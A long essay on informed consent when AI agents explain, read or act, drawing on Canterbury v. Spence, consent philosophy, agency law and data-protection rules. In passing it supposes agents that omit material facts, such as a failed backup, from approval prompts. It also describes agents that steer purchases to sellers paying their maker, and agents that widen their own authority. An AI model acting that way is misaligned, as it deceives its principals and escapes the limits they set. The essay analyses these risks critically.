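# Informed consent when an AI agent carries the information

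## Informed consent and the three places an agent can stand

Informed consent is a voluntary authorisation by a competent person who knows and understands what matters to the decision. The idea took shape in medicine during the twentieth century, when it displaced an older ethic in which patients trusted doctors to decide for them. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without informed consent wrongs that person even if the operation succeeds. The same standard now matters outside the clinic, because people have begun to make decisions about treatments, contracts and purchases based on information they get from software.

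Bioethicists usually break informed consent into five elements, which Beauchamp and Faden (1995) set out and then criticise in *Informed Consent*. Competence is the capacity to understand and decide. Disclosure means that someone passes on the relevant information, and understanding means that the person grasps it. Voluntariness means that nobody else controls the choice. The last element is the consent itself, which Beauchamp and Faden prefer to call authorisation, because the person must do more than go along with a doctor's plan. They must knowingly and intentionally permit a particular act.

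Doctors have often understood informed consent more narrowly. In a 1982 American survey that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26 percent of physicians connected the term with the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most thought of it as explaining things. Beauchamp and Faden also warn against requiring full disclosure and complete understanding, which would make consent impossible, and against treating a signature as enough, which would make the term meaningless.

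### From medical custom to the reasonable patient

American courts at first treated missing consent as battery, the wrong of touching someone without permission. Koch (2024) explains in *Reimagining Informed Consent* that battery depends only on whether the patient agreed to the procedure. A surgeon who amputated the wrong leg had committed battery, but one who amputated the correct leg without mentioning the risks generally had not. After a California court introduced the phrase "informed consent" in 1957, patients increasingly sued over what they had not been told, and many courts came to treat those claims as negligence.

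Judges then had to decide how much a doctor must tell a patient. In *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), the Kansas Supreme Court required doctors to disclose what a reasonable medical practitioner would disclose in similar circumstances. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) contrasts that rule with the one in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., based the duty on the patient's needs instead of doctors' customary practice.

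Jerry Canterbury was a nineteen-year-old FBI clerk-typist with pain between his shoulder blades. In February 1959 a neurosurgeon, William Spence, performed a laminectomy on him, an operation that removes the rear arch of a vertebra. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence answered "not anymore than any other operation." The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralyzed from the waist down. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence testified that paralysis could be expected in about one percent of laminectomies, and that he thought it bad practice to tell patients this because it might deter them from surgery they needed. The trial judge ended the case before it reached the jury, but the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial so a jury could decide whether Spence had breached his duty.

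The court had two main objections to using doctors' custom as the standard for disclosure. It doubted that any real custom existed, and feared that the lack of one would be mistaken for a custom of silence. More fundamentally, letting doctors set their own rule lets them make a decision that belongs to the patient. The court therefore measured disclosure by what the patient needs to know in order to choose. Doctors must disclose every material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in what the doctor knows or should know is the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance" to it, alone or together with other risks, when deciding whether to refuse the treatment.

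Whether a doctor must disclose a risk depends on both its likelihood and its severity. The court cited a case that required disclosure of a 1 percent chance of hearing loss, and another in which a doctor escaped liability for not mentioning a 1-in-800,000 chance of a blood disorder. It also cited a doctor who escaped liability over a 1.5 percent chance of losing an eye, so the cases do not follow a numerical threshold. The doctor must also disclose the alternatives and the likely result of doing nothing, but need not disclose dangers that everyone knows, such as infection after surgery, or ones the patient has already discovered.

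Two other parts of the ruling matter for software. The doctor has to volunteer the information, since a patient may be too frightened or know too little about medicine to ask the right question. The doctor may withhold it only in an emergency in which the patient cannot consent and delay would do harm, or when the disclosure itself would injure the patient. The doctor may not withhold it for fear that the patient will refuse.

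Hall (2024) reports in *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice* that, despite *Canterbury*, American jurisdictions are split almost in half between the two standards, with no clear trend. Hall helped draft the American Law Institute's restatement of malpractice law, which includes both, and he expects them to converge as medical schools teach doctors to think about what patients want to know. Kohn (2024), in *Informed Consent in the New Restatement on Medical Malpractice*, is less hopeful. She notes that many medical communities still accept pelvic examinations by trainees on unconscious women who never agreed to them, which is hard to reconcile with a profession committed to patient choice.

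The patient's standard is the better guide for AI agents. Their makers have no long-settled custom of disclosure to appeal to, so the danger the D.C. Circuit saw, that silence becomes the norm, is greater than it was in surgery. The test also carries over fairly easily, because the restatement already applies it to "information" in general as well as to risks. A material fact is then any fact that a reasonable person in the decider's position would attach significance to. Because the test depends on what the discloser knows about the person, an agent with access to a year of someone's messages would have more to take into account than a surgeon who has met the patient twice.

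### What an AI agent does for its principal

In law, the principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for. With an AI agent, the principal is also the one whose consent is needed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that pursue goals, often typed by a user in ordinary language, using tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. One popular agent, Manus, searches the web, develops software and buys things online. An agent can itself take the next step, which a chatbot that only answers questions leaves to the reader.

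How much the principal still decides varies by product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, uses a scale of autonomy on which the user may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To be included, a system must be able to do most tasks independently while it "still relies upon input from the principal for critical determinations". The principal has to give consent at those points, and what they know by then depends a good deal on where the agent stands.

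### Explaining, reading and asking

Suppose a surgeon recommends a laminectomy in a two-page letter, and the patient gives the letter to an agent and asks what could go wrong. The agent is explaining a professional's proposal. It may leave out a one percent risk stated in the letter, or blur it into "a small risk", so that the patient decides with less information than the surgeon disclosed. But the letter still exists, and the surgeon can answer questions and still owes the patient a proper disclosure. American law has long dealt with go-betweens in medicine. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a maker of prescription drugs meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescriber.

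Cohen studied a related arrangement, in which the doctor consults the AI and does all the explaining to the patient. As he reads the cases, a doctor is generally not liable for failing to mention the software, though he thinks a claim is more plausible if the patient asks about it, its workings are opaque, it has an outsized role in the decision, or its purpose is to cut costs.

Sometimes no professional is left to inform the patient. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe chatbots in Ghana that take down symptoms by phone and return a risk classification or a referral with no clinician involved. Some users may rely mainly on that answer to decide whether to see a doctor. In Tanzania, they write, software reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in places without a trained reader, and patients do not learn that a machine made the classification. Brown and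 Yamoah draw on documentation of these deployments and acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied how patients in the region understand such systems. The paper is therefore better evidence that a safeguard is missing than of what any given patient believed.

An agent can also read a third party's terms for a user. Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*, a law firm's account of research by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, gives the example of a shopping agent that tracks someone's subscriptions, looks for better deals and switches providers. Such an agent might find a cheaper phone contract and report its monthly price and length, but leave out the clause that lets the provider raise the price halfway through. The provider has little interest in drawing attention to that clause. The agent may have the wrong incentives too, and the regulator's research raises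 the worry that it will not be a "faithful servant". The written contract protects the user because somebody other than the agent wrote it, and anyone who doubts the agent's account can check it against the terms.

Suppose an agent tidying a company's shared drive stops to ask, "Delete 412 duplicate files?" It is asking for approval of its own next action. The office manager who has to answer did not choose the files and has not opened them. Whether they really are duplicates, whether a backup exists, and whether a colleague edited one of them that morning are all material facts, but the manager will probably learn them only if the agent includes them in the prompt. The manager has no surgeon to call or contract to check. This is the hardest of the three places for an agent to stand because the agent proposes the act, will carry it out, and is the main source of information about it.

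Medicine has long faced this difficulty. Spence proposed the laminectomy and performed it, and only he was in a position to tell Canterbury about the one percent risk. The D.C. Circuit called the patient's dependence on the doctor for such information "well-nigh abject" and based the duty to disclose on that dependence. The law of informed consent therefore developed around someone in a position close to that of an agent asking permission to act, which is a good reason to borrow from it.

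The office manager has fewer ways than a patient to check what they are told. A patient can get a second opinion, and can later sue and have the surgeon testify, which is how the one percent came out. The manager might look through the drive by hand, but that is the work the agent was meant to save, and a manager who sees thirty such prompts a day may come to approve them out of habit. An explanation that the agent writes afterwards comes from the same source as the prompt, so the manager can check independently only against a record that other software keeps, such as a file history or a backup log.

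The court also observed in a footnote that a doctor cannot disclose a risk the doctor does not know about, although the doctor may have had a duty to find out. Similarly, an agent that knows the last backup failed but leaves this out of the prompt has failed to disclose, while one that never checked the backup has failed at the job itself, and better wording would not have helped.

### Bound, told and informed

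"She consented" can mean that the approval is legally binding, that somebody told her the material information, or that she understood it. People often treat these as a single fact.

Beauchamp and Faden distinguish the first of these meanings from the last. In the first, informed consent is an autonomous authorisation, which requires substantial understanding and freedom from control. In the last, it is an approval that satisfies whatever rules a legal system or institution sets. A minor can fully understand an operation and choose it freely but still be unable to give legally valid consent, and an adult can sign a valid form without reading it. Agency and contract law determine whether a principal is bound by what an AI agent accepts, and a principal can be bound even without having seen the terms.

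The disclosure cases are about what the patient was told. The D.C. Circuit said explicitly that a doctor who makes a reasonable effort to convey enough information has met the duty, even if the patient, through no fault of the doctor's, does not fully grasp it. The restatement takes the same position. Hall defends it on practical grounds, arguing that actual understanding is an admirable aim but an unworkable test for liability, though providers must still allow for a patient's English and ability to follow. A disclosure claim also fails unless the undisclosed risk occurs and a prudent person who knew of it would have refused the treatment. A doctor may therefore win in court even though the patient was badly informed.

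Koch thinks the law requires too little. She argues that because liability depends on disclosure, doctors disclose defensively and at length, so patients understand less. She cites a study of more than 3,500 clinical decisions in which only 9 percent met the criteria for informed decision-making. Her remedy is to make the patient's own understanding a separate element of the legal claim. Some philosophers would disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* reports the view that consent is valid once a person has had a fair opportunity to understand, even if they did not take it. That seems a reasonable limit on what to blame a doctor for, but having the opportunity to understand does not make the patient informed.

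The three can come apart in almost any combination:

| Situation | Is the approval binding? | Did anyone tell the person? | Did the person understand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thoughtful fifteen-year-old agrees to surgery after a good explanation | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| An adult signs after a clear explanation that she did not follow | Usually | Yes | No |
| A specialist agrees, without any briefing, to an operation she performs herself | Usually | No | Yes |
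| An agent with authority to do so accepts terms that the user never sees | Often | No | No |

In the shared drive example, the manager's click is evidence that she authorised a deletion. The prompt shows what the agent told her, and if the agent didn't mention the failed backup, it left out a material fact. Neither the click nor the prompt shows what she thought would happen to the files.

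## Which decisions can be handed to an agent

The office manager with the shared drive at least saw a prompt before the files went. Many people would rather skip such prompts and tell an agent once what it may do. Doing so gives the agent a standing permission, which is consent in advance to a class of actions.

Suppose Ruth tells her agent, "Switch my phone contract whenever you find a cheaper one." The agent accepts a two-year contract that costs £4 a month less but lets the provider raise the price after six months. It has processed every clause, but Ruth does not even know she has a new contract. Whether she consented to the price rise depends on whether people can consent to what they have left an agent to understand. Philosophers of medicine have long debated the similar question of how much a patient must understand of what the doctor discloses.

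### Consent as the person's own understanding

The most demanding answer is that Ruth did not consent, because nobody can authorise something without knowing what it is and what it may lead to. Beauchamp and Faden hold a view of this kind, and the main codes of research ethics reflect it. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, points out that on such a view the source of the understanding doesn't matter. An agent could therefore teach Ruth about the contract as well as a salesman could, but she would still have to understand it herself.

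The usual defence of this view appeals to self-government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Informed Consent*, autonomous people act on plans they have chosen, and medicine involves matters of value and faith on which doctors have no expertise. Phone contracts also involve personal values, in a small way. Ruth may care less about £4 a month than about being free to leave in the autumn, and knowledge of tariffs doesn't settle which matters more to her.

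Dougherty supports this with a case in which a refugee is trapped in a shelled building. A medic can pull the refugee out now, with a 50 percent risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers, with a 10 percent risk that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee. The medic can also prop up the structure with a beam, which will crush the refugee's foot. They share no language, so the medic mimes the rescue, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has done all that anyone could reasonably ask, but Dougherty argues that this is not valid consent, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. The medic must therefore do what is best for the refugee, as for someone unconscious. Dougherty concludes that consent requires understanding the major risks, the benefits and the alternatives, even when the person seeking consent is blameless.

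Read strictly, a requirement of understanding rules out standing permissions, because their purpose is to let the agent act on facts that did not exist when the principal gave the permission. A defender of the requirement can reply that Ruth has to understand the permission, not each contract the agent makes under it. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much she must know about what the permission may lead to.

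The strict reading also causes trouble in medicine. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, cite a survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials. Twenty-nine percent wrongly believed that researchers had already proved the trial treatment to be the best for their cancer, and another 40 percent were unsure. Nearly two thirds failed to recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard care. If consent requires patients to understand everything they hear, much research goes ahead without consent. Few experts seem to believe that consent requires this much when pressed. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel that agreed on what people must understand before joining a biobank, a store of tissue for research. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants could not master the list even after a review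 and a second test. On several items, more than 30 percent of the panel were unwilling to turn such people away.

A softer version gives some weight to other people's understanding. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) compare a patient with a house buyer, who would never hand over their savings after one talk with the estate agent. Buyers consult relatives and lawyers, and the paper treats this reliance as part of deciding autonomously. It would add language models to those advisers. It also cites research in which people rated their own understanding of a subject higher when they believed that experts understood it and that they had access to that expertise. This should worry anyone designing an agent, because Ruth may feel she understands her phone contract merely because her agent has read it. In the paper's scheme for surgery, a doctor talks to the patient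 before the patient uses the software. The doctor then reads the software's report on what the patient asked and seemed to miss, and talks to the patient again before confirming consent.

### Disclosure and a thin understanding

Sreenivasan argued in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (*The Lancet*, 2003; another version appeared in 2007) that if so many volunteers misunderstand trials that seem perfectly ethical, the requirement that they understand may be at fault. He thinks the usual view mistakes an aspiration for a minimum standard and makes researchers wholly responsible for volunteers' comprehension. In his view, a volunteer strictly needs to understand only what consenting means and roughly what will happen, such as a series of injections.

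Sreenivasan's argument covers fewer cases than it seems to. Bromwich (2014) explains in *Understanding, interests and informed consent* that it relies on trials that an ethics committee has approved and that are worth joining for the participant's own benefit alone. In such trials, independent reviewers have already protected the volunteer's interests, so a misunderstanding does little harm. Bromwich replies that hardly any trials qualify, because research usually adds blood draws, scans or biopsies that carry risk and do the patient no good. The same condition limits what an agent's user can take from the argument. Ruth could safely know very little about her contract if someone independent of the agent that chose it had checked that it was good for her.

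Millum and Bromwich make a more general argument, using the example of a drug with four risks. In one trial, the researcher knows of only two, discloses both, and warns that there may be others. In a second trial, the researcher also knows of a third risk but discloses only the same two and gives the same warning. The volunteers in the two trials understand the same things, yet only the volunteer in the first seems to give valid consent, so a lack of understanding cannot explain the difference. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the main purpose of disclosure is to stop the person who asks for consent from controlling the decision by withholding information.

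They derive separate tests for the two parties. The person asking must disclose a fact if they know it, have reason to think it bears on the decision, and judge that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. The person consenting must understand that someone is asking for their consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they would be permitting. Context often makes much of what they would be permitting clear. In a clinic, "draw blood" means taking a small sample with a needle in the arm, so a patient who lets a nurse do it has permitted that, but not the removal of two pints.

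Ruth's standing permission does much better on this account. She knew she was giving permission and what it was for. As with "draw blood", whether "switch" covers a two-year term depends on what the word ordinarily means when a customer asks someone to arrange a phone contract. It probably covers a longer contract of a familiar kind, but it would not cover one that came with a £900 loan for a handset, even at a lower monthly price.

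Timing is a harder problem. Millum and Bromwich hold that a researcher who learned of a new risk before the trial started would have to disclose it. An agent with a standing permission is regularly in that position, because it reads the terms months after the principal gave the permission. Taken literally, the rule would require the agent to report every notable clause, which would turn the standing permission back into a series of requests. Ruth can avoid this by telling the agent that she does not want to know about ordinary terms. She then no longer reasonably expects to hear about them, so the agent withholds nothing by leaving them out.

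High-stakes decisions call for more than valid consent. Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial that would implant a device in his brain. Billy knows that surgeons will open his skull, so on their account his consent may well be valid, but they still think it wrong to enrol him. They hold that researchers also have a duty to help people decide well, which grows with what the person stands to lose. In cases like Billy's, researchers should sometimes test the person's understanding. An agent designer who used only the thin test for every decision would neglect this duty.

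### Declining the detail

Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), argue that consent sets aside, for a particular purpose, a duty people owe one another, such as the duty not to cut each other open. Lerner's review, *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), concludes from this that the standard of consent should vary with the duty, so open-heart surgery demands a higher standard than taking a pulse. Manson and O'Neill also reject the idea that information flows as if through a pipe from a full container to an empty one, because patients interpret what they hear, doubt it and draw conclusions from it. No consent can spell everything out, and more specific consent is not always better.

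A standing permission looks much like such a waiver. Ruth ordinarily has a claim that nobody make contracts in her name, and she has waived it for phone contracts that cost less. She has not waived her claim to honest dealing, or agreed to let the agent's maker take a commission for steering her to one provider. Lerner complains that the book offers almost no case studies, which matters here because the hard part is saying where one waiver ends and the next begins.

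People can arguably waive information as well. Dougherty argues that most people tick the box saying they have read the terms and conditions when everyone knows they have not, and that they take responsibility for their ignorance if the terms are of reasonable length. Likewise, a patient who chooses not to learn a fact from a proper disclosure cannot complain afterwards of not knowing it. Manson and O'Neill are uncertain support for this view. Dougherty reads them as holding that the person must understand whatever the other side has to disclose, since they regard consent as successful communication.

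One objection is that people normally have to know of a risk to accept it. A novice diver who doesn't know that deep water exerts pressure can hardly accept the dangers of pressure. Dougherty answers that people can know how likely and how bad an outcome is without knowing its nature. A doctor may fail to make a patient understand what an operation's side effects are, but still convey that minor ones are likely. The patient can then take responsibility for not knowing the rest. This works only for lesser facts. Nobody can take responsibility for not knowing that major risks exist, how large they are, or what the alternatives are.

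Dougherty's discussion of surprises comes closer still to a standing permission. Taylor asks Cameron for permission to spring a surprise, without saying what it will be, and Cameron agrees. If the surprise turns out to be a punch, Cameron can fairly say that the permission didn't cover it, because people who agree to a surprise have a rough class of actions in mind and consent only to those. Dougherty is less sure about a surprise that Cameron could never have imagined. An AI agent may pursue a goal by means its principal would not think of, so that uncertainty is a reason to describe the permitted actions as well as the goal.

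In medicine, an advance research directive is similar to a standing permission. People use it to agree to take part in studies after they have lost the capacity to decide. *Advance research directives* considers making the validity of such consent no longer depend on how much the person understood, because there are limits on what anyone can disclose in advance. That goes too far for agents because Ruth, unlike the patient, will be around and competent when the agent acts, so it can still ask her about anything she didn't foresee.

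Dougherty's position seems the best fit for agents. Ruth may leave the clauses to the agent as long as she knows how bad the result could be. The agent cannot tell her this about contracts it has yet to find, but she can set a limit in advance. If she tells it "no more than £25 a month, for no longer than twelve months", she knows before anyone reads a clause that the worst case is £300. If she tells it to switch "whenever you find a cheaper one", she limits very little, because a lower price in March reveals almost nothing about what she will owe over two years. It is hard to say that in consenting to a switch she also consented to an open-ended price rise.

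### What agency law asks of a human agent

The phone company cares about Ruth's permission for a different reason, because it needs to know whether she is a customer. Agency law has long dealt with people who make bargains for others, and the American Law Institute sets out the American rules in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares those rules with how computer scientists think about agents. Both fields start from the fact that instructions are never complete. If someone tells an agent to send a document overnight, the agent may choose the courier, because agency law gives agents the authority they reasonably understand they need. An agent authorized to spend $100 who spends $150 may have to pay the difference.

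Human agents also owe their principals a duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai imagine software that looks for an item under $500, finds it at both $425 and $450, and pays $450 because the company behind the software has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach that duty, and the buyer might never find out. Riedl and Desai stress that a program is not an agent in the legal sense and that legal penalties cannot discipline it. The Restatement also treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. Its rules on what a principal must know are therefore more a model for AI agents than binding law.

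Section 8.11 requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent knows or should know, if the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties. The principal can narrow this duty by saying what they do not want to hear. Under Section 8.06, an agent who seeks consent to a conflict of interest must act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose all material facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, unless the principal already knows them or has indicated a wish not to. The consent may cover a single transaction or a specified type of transaction expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. A principal can therefore give standing permission and decline details, even for conflicts of interest, but cannot give blanket consent to whatever the agent may do.

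Section 4.06 of the Restatement covers ratification, which is approval after the fact of something the agent had no authority to do. Suppose Ruth's agent exceeds her instructions, then shows her the message "New contract active, saving £4 a month", and she taps "OK". Under the Restatement's rule, her approval does not bind her if she did not know the material facts and was unaware that she did not know them. If she realised she had not seen some of the terms and approved anyway, it could bind her. Dougherty draws a similar distinction between people who choose their ignorance and people who merely suffer from it.

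Section 5.03 is less favorable to principals. When a principal deals with a third party, it attributes to the principal what the agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. There are exceptions, such as when the agent acts against the principal's interests. If Ruth had used a human broker who read the price-rise clause, she could not tell the phone company that she had no notice of it. The rule is fair enough because the broker owed her that information and she can sue the broker for withholding it. If courts applied the same rule to AI agents, Ruth would be held to have notice of the clause her agent had read, but she could not sue the agent. She would need a claim against the company that made or ran it. In either case, the rule decides who bears a loss but does not make Ruth better informed.

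### Contracts and data consents that nobody read

American contract law can bind Ruth more directly. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. Ruth therefore cannot avoid a contract solely because she did not know what her agent had agreed to. She can still raise the usual defences, and other law determines what the terms are.

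Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, worries that this exposure grows unnoticed as companies revise their terms and agents carry on under the old ones. Kadaboina once built a system for a consumer technology company that recorded which version of its terms each user had accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen, so the records were proof of acceptance but not of understanding. Kadaboina proposes that, for every action, agents log the clause they checked and why they went ahead. Ruth could use such a log in April to find out what happened in March. But it would not show that she had understood anything at the time, and it would rely on the agent's own account of its actions.

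European lawyers tend to start with what the user has authorized. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, writes that consent always comes from a person and that an agent's click binds the user only within the authority the user gave, unless the other side could reasonably rely on the agent appearing to have authority. Rida expects the European Union's digital identity wallet to help by carrying a certificate that merchants can check, which might state that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person.

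An agent may also need permission from the company whose service it uses, as well as from the user. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that people who may use a service should ordinarily be free to use it through an agent. But they see a standard emerging in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over a shopping agent that would require authorisation from both the user and the platform.

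Data protection law is much stricter about consent itself. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it by a statement or a clear affirmative act. To be informed, they should know at least who will use the data and for what purposes. In the 2019 *Planet49* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a box the website had already ticked was not valid consent to cookies. An agent probably could not turn an instruction such as "accept whatever you have to" into valid consent, because it specifies no company and no purpose. "Let this newspaper count my visits" is much more likely to suffice because it specifies both.

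Lawmakers have begun to write rules for consent that software sends. A German regulation that took effect in April 2025 lets approved services store people's choices about cookies and pass them on to websites, though websites may choose whether to take part. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring websites to accept machine-readable signals that give or refuse consent, and requiring larger browser makers to let users send them. The proposal exempted media services. It also kept the existing conditions for valid consent, so a signal could not substitute for a person's own consent.

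Refusals are easier to automate than consent. California requires businesses to honour a browser signal that opts a person out of the sale of their data, and a 2025 law requires browsers to offer such a signal from January 2027. The difference also has a philosophical basis. Bromwich argues that people who refuse something in ignorance may miss a benefit, but nobody wrongs them, whereas consent permits what would otherwise violate their rights. An agent can therefore refuse for its principal with much less detailed instructions than it needs to consent. This argument is weaker when an offer will not come again, such as a job or a place in a trial.

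### What the public makes of Consent-GPT

Surgeons already delegate part of the consent process, often to junior doctors who will not perform the operation. In 2024 a group of bioethicists discussed handing it to a language model, which they called Consent-GPT. Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues then surveyed the British public about the idea in *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025). They recruited 416 adults in November 2024 and kept the 376 who passed attention and comprehension checks.

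Each participant read about Robin, who needs an operation to remove a diseased gallbladder, and saw the same conversation about risks, benefits and alternatives, written by GPT-4. About a third read that Robin had this conversation with the surgeon, another third with a junior doctor, and the rest with Consent-GPT. In every version, Robin signed the consent form and the surgeon reviewed the paperwork before operating. Participants then rated statements from 0 to 100. The measure of validity combined their ratings of three statements about whether the consent was meaningful, sufficient and proper.

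| Response | Consent-GPT | Junior doctor | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the consent was valid | 87.6% | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| Strongly agreed that it was valid | 62.8% | 88.5% | 86.3% |
| Would be satisfied with the process | 59.5% | 93.1% | 96.8% |
| Median support for suing over a complication Robin had heard about | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Median support for suing over one that nobody had mentioned | 81 | 71 | 75 |

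Most people accepted the consent that Consent-GPT obtained as valid, but far fewer would have been happy with it, even though the descriptions favoured the software. Robin could consult it at any time for two weeks, but had only ten minutes with either doctor on the morning of surgery. On a ten-point scale of trust in medical advice, participants rated doctors 8.4 on average and specialised AI 4.1. On the question of lawsuits, whether Robin had been told about the complication mattered much more than who had obtained the consent.

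These are lay opinions about a story, and they may be lenient. Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the public cares more about whether a patient was capable of deciding than about whether the patient was well informed. In the survey's story, the AI only explains, while Robin still makes the decision and a surgeon still checks it. The survey therefore gives some support for letting software do the explaining, but none for letting an agent sign the consent form.

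### Sorting the decisions

Rida sorts agents by how much they do, from preparing a purchase for a human to confirm up to running a chain of purchases and payments across several services. That is useful for choosing safeguards, but consent depends more on what the principal could lose and on whether they can know its size beforehand. A renewal is low-risk for a magazine and not for a lease. The arguments about understanding and the rules of agency law together suggest this division:

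| Who decides | Which decisions | Examples | What the principal must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may decide | Small or easily reversed, of a kind the principal would expect, with no conflict of interest | Comparing tariffs, sorting post, refusing tracking cookies | The kind of thing the agent will do and how to stop it |
| The agent may decide within stated limits | Commitments of money, time or data whose worst case the principal can cap | Switching a phone contract, booking travel, deleting files that have a working backup | The cap, how long the permission lasts, whom the agent may deal with and who pays its maker |
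| The principal must decide | Serious harm that no cap can contain, or a choice that the law reserves to the person | Surgery, joining a drug trial, giving up a right to sue, agreeing to a new use of health records | The major risks and benefits, and the alternatives |

When the principal has to make a decision, the agent can still find the options, explain them and prepare the form. The principal also has to decide two kinds of request even when little money is involved. One is a request to accept a conflict of interest on the part of the agent or its maker, because the party asking stands to gain. The other is a request to widen the agent's own authority, because an agent that could grant itself new permissions could get around any limit in the table.

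A decision can also change groups as new facts come in. An agent with limits can delete duplicates while the backup works. If the last backup failed, the deletion may be permanent, and the office manager should decide. The principal or their organisation should set the limits that trigger such a change, rather than leave them to the agent's judgment in each case.

Ruth's instruction needs only a little rewriting. "Switch my phone contract if you can save me at least £3 a month, for no more than twelve months, with no price rises during the term, and ask me again next January" would have ruled out the March contract, and she still would not have had to read the small print.

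## Why a drug maker may warn the doctor instead of the patient

When Ruth leaves the small print to her agent, she relies on it to tell her about anything that would change her mind. American courts have dealt with a similar arrangement for about sixty years. A drug company tells doctors about a drug's dangers, a doctor decides whether to prescribe it, and the patient learns what the doctor passes on. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the company meets its duty by adequately warning the doctor, even if the patient hears nothing.

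### From the user to the prescriber

Manufacturers ordinarily have to warn the people who use their products about hidden dangers. Someone who buys cough syrup off the shelf can read the warning on the bottle. But the makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices owe the warning to the doctor, as Justice Groban (2024) explains in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, a California Supreme Court decision. They must tell doctors about any risk that is more than negligible, unless the medical profession already knows about it.

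The phrase "learned intermediary" apparently comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a 1966 federal appeals court decision. Sterling sold chloroquine for arthritis and lupus, and the drug could damage patients' eyes. Sterling lost, according to *Krug v. Sterling Drug*, a later case about the same drug. The doctrine does not protect a company that leaves doctors uninformed.

Judge John Minor Wisdom gave the classic explanation of the rule in *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974), a vaccine case. He described prescription drugs as "esoteric in formula and varied in effect." The prescribing doctor knows both the drug and the patient, and weighs the benefits against the dangers for that person. Companies that sell medicines over the counter have to warn the buyer, since no doctor has made that judgment. Justice O'Hern (1999) quotes Wisdom's explanation in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories*, in which New Jersey's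 highest court held that a company that advertised a contraceptive implant to women could owe them a warning too.

The American Law Institute restated the rule in 1997, in section 6(d) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under that section, a prescription drug or device is not reasonably safe if its maker fails to give reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks to:

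1. prescribers and others who provide care, if they are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm" by following them; or
2. the patient, when the maker knows or has reason to know that health-care providers will not be in that position.

Warning someone with a medical title is enough only if that person can reduce the risk, for example by choosing another drug or lowering the dose. If the drug maker has reason to know that no provider will be able to do so, it must warn the patient.

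The doctrine now has some support in every American state. Justice Owens (2022) says so in *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly and Company*, a decision of Washington's highest court, relying partly on a list in the drug maker's brief. Bexis (2024), writing on a blog by lawyers who defend drug and device companies, counted statutes or high court decisions in 38 states and the District of Columbia. Only Rhode Island, South Dakota and Vermont had no binding appellate decision, and federal trial courts had applied the doctrine in all three. West Virginia's highest court rejected it in 2007, but Bexis reports that a statute has since overturned that decision.

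States still differ on the details. *One headcount to learned intermediary rule them all*, a survey for defence lawyers by the law firm Reed Smith, cites decisions in Alabama and Arkansas that extend the rule to pharmacists, who then generally have no duty to warn customers about side effects. In those states, a drug's maker and the pharmacist may both know its dangers, and generally neither has to tell the patient.

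### Four premises

In *Perez*, O'Hern identified four premises behind the doctrine, drawing on an article by the legal scholar Lars Noah.

**The doctor-patient relationship.** Judges do not want to come between doctors and their patients. A patient who gets a leaflet that contradicts the doctor may lose trust in the doctor. Bexis (2026) reports that courts still rely on this reason, and that Washington's highest court has called it the main one for adopting the rule there. Bexis adds that doctors often prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, and that legally required warnings from makers could interfere. This reason has limits, because under *Canterbury* a doctor may not hide a material risk for fear that the patient will refuse. An accurate warning therefore does no harm merely by making a patient hesitate.

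One premise of the doctrine concerns the patient's consent, and O'Hern and Noah describe it very differently. Noah argued that doctors have to obtain informed consent anyway and may be better than a company at explaining the risks. O'Hern recast the premise as a relic of the days when doctors were assumed to know best and the patient's consent hardly mattered, which means that the rise of informed consent undermines the doctrine. In Noah's version, the doctrine depends on informed consent, because the doctor's duty to the patient makes it safe to excuse the company. Noah's version is easier to reconcile with modern law, and the California court later reasoned in much the same way.

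One argument for warning the doctor instead was that the maker could not reach patients. Pharmacists usually dispensed pills from bulk containers, so a leaflet in the original package never reached the patient. This argument became weaker once drug companies began to advertise on television.

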